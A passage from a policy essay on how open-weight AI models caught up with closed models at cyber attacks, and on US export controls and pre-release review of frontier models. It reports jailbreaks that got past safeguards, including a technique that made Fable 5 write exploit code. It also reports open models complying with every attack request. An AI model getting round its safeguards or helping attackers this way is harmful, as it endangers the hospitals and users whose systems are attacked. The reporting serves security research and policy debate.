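| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full takeovers of that network, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any command on the target. But it did take over the simulated company network once, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on which skill is measured.

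The two institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for this comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on, but it still attempted every attack. Because the public versions of closed models have safeguards, a criminal would find a smaller gap between them and Kimi K3 than the table suggests, and might prefer Kimi K3 because it complies, even though it is weaker. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's parameters (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

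### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the parameters for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

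Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3's overall skill lower, putting it six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Counting back from August, that would make it about as good as closed models from before Mythos Preview.

Even so, a model at that level can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with Firefox. The browser's developers publish each security fix in its open code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 read these fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and built a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and cost about $1,000 in computing per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

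The $1,000 figure excludes most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment. A beginner couldn't have done this for $1,000, but someone who obtained their finished set-up might be able to. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attacks on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

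### The jump arrives in an open model

On 8 December AISI published a test of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi took it over in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi did not refuse any requests. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

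This largely answers the question AISI left open in July. Open-weight models matched the spring's jump on cyber ranges about as quickly as they had matched earlier, smaller advances. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the cyber capabilities available to everyone have risen.

Before publishing the parameters, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it to make the model less dangerous, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). AISI's results suggest that plenty of skill remained, at least for attacking networks. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's online service, so its results don't show what someone could achieve by retraining a downloaded copy.

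Closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved in every completed run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, an equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027. This projection assumes that the next advance will be no harder to copy than the last one.

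### Can better software replace a better model?

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026, later revised) argues that policymakers are restricting too little. The paper calls restricting the model "necessary but not sufficient" because the ability to attack belongs to a whole system: the model, the software around it and the way people use it.

In their main experiment, Riegler and colleagues used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. Several copies of the model searched it with the help of conventional tools, including pattern matching, a hand-made collection of inputs likely to cause trouble, and a program that detects memory errors. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts,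 the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two.

A second experiment used five copies of the same small model to attack the safeguards of two larger ones. An AI judge rated 40 percent of the 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who read the answers found nothing harmful that an attacker could act on. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 60.9 percent of attacks as successful and the person 45.8 percent. A crude score can therefore make a fairly safe model look unsafe, which matters if a government uses such scores to decide which models to restrict.

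Both experiments support the claim about measurement. Crediting a score of nine out of nine to the model would be badly misleading.

They provide much weaker support for the policy claim. The flaw-finding experiment relied almost entirely on conventional tools, and another part of the system also found the one flaw credited to the model. Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the system over five versions to find these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They acknowledge that they didn't test a larger model, so they can't compare the value of a better model with that of better software. An opponent could even cite the result in favour of restriction, because the weak model was almost useless to anyone who couldn't build the tools.

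They reply that serious attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can build the tools, and that others can copy them once somebody publishes them. This is convincing about states, but for everyone else the argument depends on how well the tools work on software they weren't built for.

AgentFlow, a system they cite from other researchers, is much better evidence. It automatically searches for better harnesses, and with an open-weight model it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of them critical. The vendor confirmed all ten. The search used 192 chips for a week, which would cost nearly $100,000 at $3 per chip per hour. In a separate comparison on 89 computer tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. A good harness can therefore make an open-weight model more dangerous than its test scores suggest, and the measured gap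 of 4 to 7 months may overstate how far behind an attacker with money and skill would be.

Riegler and colleagues concede that restrictions still buy time, but only against particular exploits for particular products. They argue that general ability had already spread by 30 April, when AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview.

But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, with safeguards and a company that could ban users. Its release doubled the number of companies with this ability without giving it to everyone. Attackers had to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, which, according to AISI's evidence, arrived in the autumn. Restricting access therefore delayed attackers by several months, although a well-funded team with something like AgentFlow may have needed less time.

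### Should developers publish the parameters?

Open-weight models are useful to defenders for some of the same reasons that attackers like them. A hospital can use one to examine its code and network plans without sending them to an AI company. No company can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it, which also appeals to governments that depend on foreign suppliers. Open-weight models also cost less. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. When Anthropic's safeguards got in the way of Hugging Face's defence in July, Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

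Outsiders can also study an open-weight model closely, and some safety research is impossible without access to the parameters. Riegler and colleagues published their own attack software partly for this reason. They argue that if researchers need a company's permission to test its claims, the company controls who can contradict it, and that this most hurts the researchers and defenders with the least money.

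The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If a developer later discovers a new kind of misuse, it can only publish a safer version and hope criminals switch to it. Even if they do, they can train away that version's refusals too.

Downloadable models may also give poorer defenders only limited independence. A clinic, for example, can't run a model of Kimi K3's size on an office computer, so it would have to rent the model from a hosting company. Many criminals would have to do the same, which gives hosting companies a chance to spot them. The companies don't seem to be doing so. Ament and colleagues attacked Firefox without triggering safeguards at any provider they used.

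The case for publishing a model is strongest when it is well behind the frontier, because attackers gain little from another model like those they already have. The case is weakest when the model can find many flaws that nobody has fixed yet. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a compromise in which Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a model is dangerous, but hospitals can't fix much in that time.

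### What six months are worth

Suppose a company restricts a model for six months, until an open-weight equivalent appears. The delay helps a hospital only if, by then, people have found the flaws that the model can find in the hospital's systems, written patches and installed them.

Faster repair can give defenders several times as long to find flaws during the same six-month delay. If a software maker takes the customary 90 days to write a patch and hospitals take another eight weeks to install it, repair takes about 21 of the 26 weeks, so defenders have to find and report the flaw in the first five. If the maker needs two weeks and hospitals install the patch within one, defenders have 23 weeks to find and report it.

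Defenders also have to choose what to fix first. At the recent pace of about three patches a day, open-source maintainers would fix around 550 of Anthropic's findings in six months, out of tens of thousands of candidates. Those 550 should include the serious flaws in programs that essential services rely on and outsiders can reach over the internet, such as the hospital's file-transfer program, and in the components that many such programs share. Minor flaws in rarely used software can wait. During the same six months, operators should disconnect whatever they can't patch.

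Software makers also need to change how they deliver patches, or the patches will help attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, then getting it to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Once the open-weight model is released, defenders can run it against their own systems to check whether the delay helped them. If the model breaks into a hospital's systems through a flaw that the hospital learned about from the restricted model months earlier, the delay did not help.

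If open-weight models stay about six months behind restricted ones, each new restricted model gives defenders another six months to fix flaws. A browser maker that finds and repairs flaws within weeks could stay ahead of open-weight models for years. A hospital that needs nine months would be exposed for about three months each time. The AI company couldn't protect the hospital by restricting its model for longer, because attackers would already be using another developer's model.

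## Should governments decide who uses them?

Unlike a company, a government can pass a law requiring every developer on its territory to hold a model back, and its courts can punish those that ignore it. The United States has no such law for frontier models. In 2026 it relied on export rules and a presidential order that asks companies to cooperate. The export rules led Anthropic to switch off two models ten days after the president signed the order.

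### Executive Order 14409

President Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives had objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following system:

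1. A group of agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, develops a classified benchmark, which is a secret way of testing models' cyber skills.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early.
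4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Sharing a model is voluntary, and the order rules out using this system to require a licence or permit for releasing one. But a developer can't opt out of the label. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies can't see or contest the benchmark. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also gives no one the right to enforce it in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would need another law to sue under.

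The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In terms of competence, the NSA is a sensible choice because its staff know how real attacks work and can tell a serious exploit from a trivial one, but it is a problem that the agency also carries out attacks.

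The order directs CISA to help small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But it provides no new money, and CISA has lost almost a third of its staff. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for it. The paper also warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

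### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with developers, and an unnamed White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that staff from more than ten technology companies went through the framework at the White House on 4 August, but that some were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Only participating companies would get to see the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

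Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts open models. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to hand its model to the NSA anyway, so the exemption mostly affects American developers. It is still an odd choice, because nobody can withdraw published parameters, so a check before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

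The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. Publishing the names of trusted partners might also help thieves decide whom to steal a model from. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis, which the government hasn't published either.

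Secrecy also favours large companies, because a company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a start-up may not know that it should contact the reviewers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of its preview.

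Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement that month, but that the government declined to produce the key documents at the end of October.

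Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government letter of 30 October that lists 30 withheld records, 60 pages in all, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The first is surprising because the official who announced the framework in August had implied that it was unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the document contains some classified passages or the government has changed its position. In early November, the public still couldn't read any of the framework.

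### The June shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply.

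The letter treated access by foreigners as an export, and the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos and was also affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern turned out to involve a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July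 that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and that the rules didn't require them to.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found one that unlocked the model's dangerous skills in general. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw models over such findings, almost all new releases would stop. To support this, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

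If those tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere everything the shutdown kept from them. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said the Commerce Department assesses such risks at CAISI. Commerce could still reply that one jailbreak suggests there may be others, and that a pause of a few days is a precaution that does little harm because a company can switch a closed model back on.

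That reply is weaker for Mythos 5. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. Cutting them off for two weeks mainly interrupted defensive work, for about a tenth of the roughly five months before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on cyber ranges.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov puts their number at around 100. By comparison, roughly 200 firms had been able to use Mythos, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The approved organisations were American, so foreign members of Glasswing had to wait. The government published neither the list of approved organisations nor its criteria for choosing them.

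On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

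Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for joint research. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. These promises may well be useful, but Anthropic had just lost its best product for almost three weeks and could hardly refuse to make them.

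### Is using a model an export?

American export rules cover more than goods that cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law can treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule makes sense for blueprints, because the colleague could take the knowledge home.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the deemed-export rule makes sense for a chatbot. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. The export-control office explained in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

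The government's best counter-argument is that a foreign company may be able to copy much of a model's skill by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. Access would then give away some of the technology. But the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of slow, imperfect copying doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

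The department's other legal basis looks strained too. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet its letter covered all foreigners except lawful US residents, so even a nurse in Canada lost access. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. This lets officials act within hours, but other companies have to guess what the rule is.

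The letter of 26 June partly solved the practical problem. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the letter exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, so an approved company didn't have to separate its staff by nationality. The letter didn't settle the legal question. One customer had sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have little to decide until it imposes them again.

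### How voluntary is the system?

The order of 2 June relies on voluntary cooperation, but the shutdown showed companies what could happen if they didn't cooperate. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners in late June at the administration's request, and officials reportedly had to approve the customers one by one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement a soft compliance system, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security, 高 reports.

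A company might prefer an actual licensing law, which would specify what the developer had to prove, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. Here the government gets much of the power of a licensing authority without those duties. In August, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic. 高 reports that no single official was in charge of the policy.

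### Agencies that both defend and attack

The NSA protects the US government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. It therefore has a reason to report a flaw in a common file-transfer program, and also a reason to use that flaw to get into someone else's server. A model that finds such flaws is useful for both jobs.

Three days after the June order, Trump signed a security memorandum that directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. So the NSA's director helps decide which models need special handling while the NSA wants to use them. Under the framework, the government can have a covered model for 30 days before the first trusted partner gets it. A model that can take over a simulated company network in 15 hours could find many flaws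 in that time. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during this period, but any such limits are in the unpublished documents. Nobody has shown that the NSA has misused early access, but outsiders have no way to check.

Civilian defenders have had a harder time. Nextgov reports that Anthropic's effort to spread Mythos across the government ran into difficulties at times, including at a key cybersecurity agency that was an obvious candidate to use it. The article doesn't name the agency, but the description fits CISA. If intelligence agencies get the model first and the agency that warns hospitals gets it late, the government is distributing it in a way that favours attack over defence.

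The clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, raises a similar worry. The White House launched it in July to collect reports of flaws from many industries and decide which to fix first. The Treasury set it up in consultation with the NSA and others. A list of serious unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker, and the order does not prohibit using it for espionage. Companies also need legal protection before they share such information. That protection comes from a 2015 law that lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and that Congress has since extended for short periods.

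The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published its charter in 2017. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA runs the secretariat. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying or law enforcement. If the members can't agree, they vote. The government then tells the software's maker or keeps the flaw secret, and the board reviews the secret flaws each year.

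When a government keeps a software flaw secret, the flaw can leak and be used in attacks. The NSA had an exploit for Windows called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so hospitals that hadn't installed it share the blame. But they might have had years to install it if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it.

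AI changes the calculation in two ways. First, keeping a flaw secret is safer when few others are likely to find it, as RAND's figures from before AI suggested. If attackers everywhere can now run similar models on the same code, a secret flaw is more likely to hurt the country that kept it, which is a reason to disclose more. Second, AI could greatly increase the number of flaws to review. US intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 fiscal year, while Anthropic's models alone have found almost 38,000 candidate flaws in open-source software. A board of officials can't debate thousands of flaws, so if agencies search with frontier models, they will need a default rule. Disclosing everything except a few special cases would be the safest default for hospitals, although the NSA would lose some of its access to foreign networks.

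The charter also allows for agreements with outside partners that restrict what the government may disclose. Anyone could easily check whether an AI company has such an agreement if the terms of the new framework were public.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began months before the export order, and it was about the government's own use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept such limits. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court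 for the Northern District of California, describes the measures this way and calls the record justifying them "slim".

The court had temporarily blocked parts of the designation in March. In August it ruled that the designation didn't rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in a parallel case a month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

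The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, because voters choose the government that commands the armed forces and nobody elected Anthropic. A general who relies on a model in a crisis can't have the supplier decide partway through an operation that it breaks the terms of service. If every supplier set its own limits, private companies would be setting part of the country's defence policy.

But any company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the Pentagon could have met this concern by buying from someone else. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further. The security claim is also harder to believe because the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos in June, while the Pentagon was still calling the company a risk.

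Congress should set limits on mass surveillance because it can bind every agency, whichever model the agency uses. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on what the state does with these tools. That check is weak because a rival can accept the contract, and it gets weaker if companies expect to be punished for refusing.

### Public authority, secrecy and power

Governments have information and powers that companies lack, and they are accountable to the public in ways that companies are not. A government's intelligence agencies may know that a hostile state is preparing to attack the power grid. A government can also bind all developers at once, so that the most optimistic developer doesn't decide for everyone. When Anthropic finds a criminal among its customers, it can only close the account, but the Justice Department can prosecute, and the June order directs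 it to prioritize such cases. Voters can remove a government, and courts can overrule it.

Those last checks depend on people knowing what the government has done. A judge could weigh the Pentagon's reasons because the government had to produce a record. Outsiders can't weigh the reasons for choosing the 100 organisations that got Mythos 5 back first. The list may have been excellent, but a hospital that wasn't on it can't find out why. In this respect the government is no better than Anthropic, which didn't publish its criteria for Glasswing either.

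Politics makes the secrecy worse. The administration that punished Anthropic in March, unlawfully in one court's view, was deciding in June whether the company could sell its main product. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that a government with this record doesn't deserve blind trust. There is no evidence that the fight over military contracts caused the export order, and OpenAI, which had no such fight, faced limits in the same month. But even a fairer government would face the same suspicion if it worked in secret, because outsiders couldn't tell a security decision from a favour or a punishment.

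Concentration of power worries me more than any single decision. When companies control access, a researcher whom OpenAI rejects can try Anthropic or Google. That researcher would have no alternative if one group of officials saw every powerful model first, helped pick the next users and employed the country's best hackers. The current system is still formally voluntary and some distance from that extreme. Giving the government first access also leaves defenders less time. If open-weight models follow about five months behind, 30 days of government-only access could use up a fifth of the lead that trusted partners would otherwise have.

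There is a strong case for letting a government stop a dangerous release, since no company should make the final decision about a risk to millions of people. Anthropic agrees, provided the power comes from a transparent and fair law. The events of 2026 offer much less support for letting the same officials choose a model's customers in private.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain's AISI tests frontier models, often before release, but has no power to block them. It depends on companies for access. It was among the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

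This has made AISI more open than its American counterparts. It publishes its methods and results, including the configuration error in Zero Energy and the attacks that its own agents made on outsiders. A company risks less by cooperating with a tester that can't stop its product, and an institute that doesn't choose customers can't favour any of them. AISI has some connection to the intelligence agency GCHQ, whose NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, but GCHQ doesn't decide which models AISI calls dangerous.

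The weakness is obvious when a company doesn't want to wait. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. OpenAI had already given that model its highest danger rating, so the test probably wouldn't have changed the decision to release it. But if a company hid or ignored a bad result, AISI could do little more than publish what it knew, and only if its agreement with the company allowed that.

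The United States has a similar body, CAISI, which had tested models under voluntary agreements well before the June order. The main difference in 2026 was that the Commerce Department could act on a suspicion within hours, whereas British officials would have had to ask the developer. Asking might have produced a better result, given how thin the public evidence for the June order was, but a developer could have refused. AISI and CAISI jointly reported in the summer that Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network, and Moonshot published the parameters anyway. A British power to block releases wouldn't have prevented that either, because Moonshot is in Beijing and people in Britain could have downloaded the model from a server abroad.

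## What happens to countries without their own frontier models?

Britain can at least test American models, often before release. Most other governments learn about a new model when the public does, and then depend on a foreign company and its government for permission to use it.

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to build and run frontier models and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They apply the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it and watch what passes through it. For example, a finance ministry that asks an American model to search its tax software for flaws may lose access to the model halfway through, after it has already shown a foreign company where the software is weak.

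The US government had planned to ration access well before the order of June 2026. A rule from January 2025 put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got the best terms, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The June order was cruder because it treated allies and rivals alike.

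### The June shutdown outside the United States

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic regardless of who ran the servers. Some companies had already built the models into their daily work, and that work stopped mid-task. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

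The practical damage was probably small. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that few institutions had come to depend on either model. Fable 5 had been public for less than a week. The order covered only the two newest models, so a bank in Frankfurt could go back to an older one.

Banks still had reason to worry, because their continuity plans cover supplier bankruptcies and outages, after which the supplier normally tries to restore service. In June the supplier wanted to restore service but was legally barred from doing so. A bank that had spent a year building its fraud checks around one model would have faced much more disruption that month.

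Some organisations with the earlier Mythos Preview kept their access, including the industrial security company Dragos and the American network equipment maker Cisco, which could go on using it to search for flaws. But the shutdown cut off ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that advises 27 countries on cyber defence, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

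### Who got the restricted models, and how late

Every launch partner in Project Glasswing had its headquarters in the United States. Mosk reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June but did not name them.

The European Union had to negotiate for five months to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised access in June. On 10 September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the model and was testing it, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. Euronews noted that this was three months after the first selected partners got access. ENISA still had no access to the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's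 *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

By then the delay mattered less than it would have in June, because OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which is better than Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Having a second supplier seems to have helped the EU at least as much as five months of talks with the first. But the delay used up most of the head start, because two months later anyone could download an open-weight model that attacks networks about as well as Mythos 5.

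Less is public about Japan and India. Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June, so its announcement doesn't show whether any were Japanese or Indian. Both countries have prepared for losing access with national programmes that don't aim to match the frontier. Japan pays for a few domestic models and some computing power as a fallback. Together, Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for more than two thirds of disclosed government funding for national AI programmes. India supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages, and uses them in health and education.

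African countries had less access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) found no African government, network operator or university among the published members of Anthropic's programme, although the unnamed 150 could include some. OpenAI has named companies with access to its most permissive tier, including Accenture, KPMG, PwC and CrowdStrike. None of the named companies is African, according to enamara's commentary *Access to what on whose terms*, which gives the Nairobi security firm Serianu as an example of who is missing. A Kenyan bank might still hire one of the approved firms to test its systems, but it would be paying a foreign consultancy for work that a local firm, which knows Kenyan systems better, isn't allowed to do with the same tools.

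Africa also has a problem that giving a few African organisations access to Mythos wouldn't solve. The Chinese company Huawei built an estimated 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks, Gorsky reports. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from its models, so Huawei can't use Mythos to check that equipment. The African states that bought it got good prices and financing, and could hardly have foreseen this. It is some consolation that, in Mosk's data, more independent researchers were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products after Glasswing began.

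### The cost of training at the frontier

A country could avoid all this by training its own frontier model, but very few can afford to. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a government that budgeted $1 billion for a model would need about $12 billion two years later to keep up. At the slower rate measured since 2016, 2.4-fold a year, it would need almost $6 billion.

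Training a model is only part of its cost. The figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, except for the first row, which is the second row scaled down to 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3.

| Installation | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 64 chips, to run one large open-weight model | $2–3 million | 0.1 megawatts |
| 100,000 chips, a normal frontier cluster in 2026 | $3–5 billion | 130–180 megawatts |
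| A one-gigawatt data centre | $40 billion | 1,000 megawatts |

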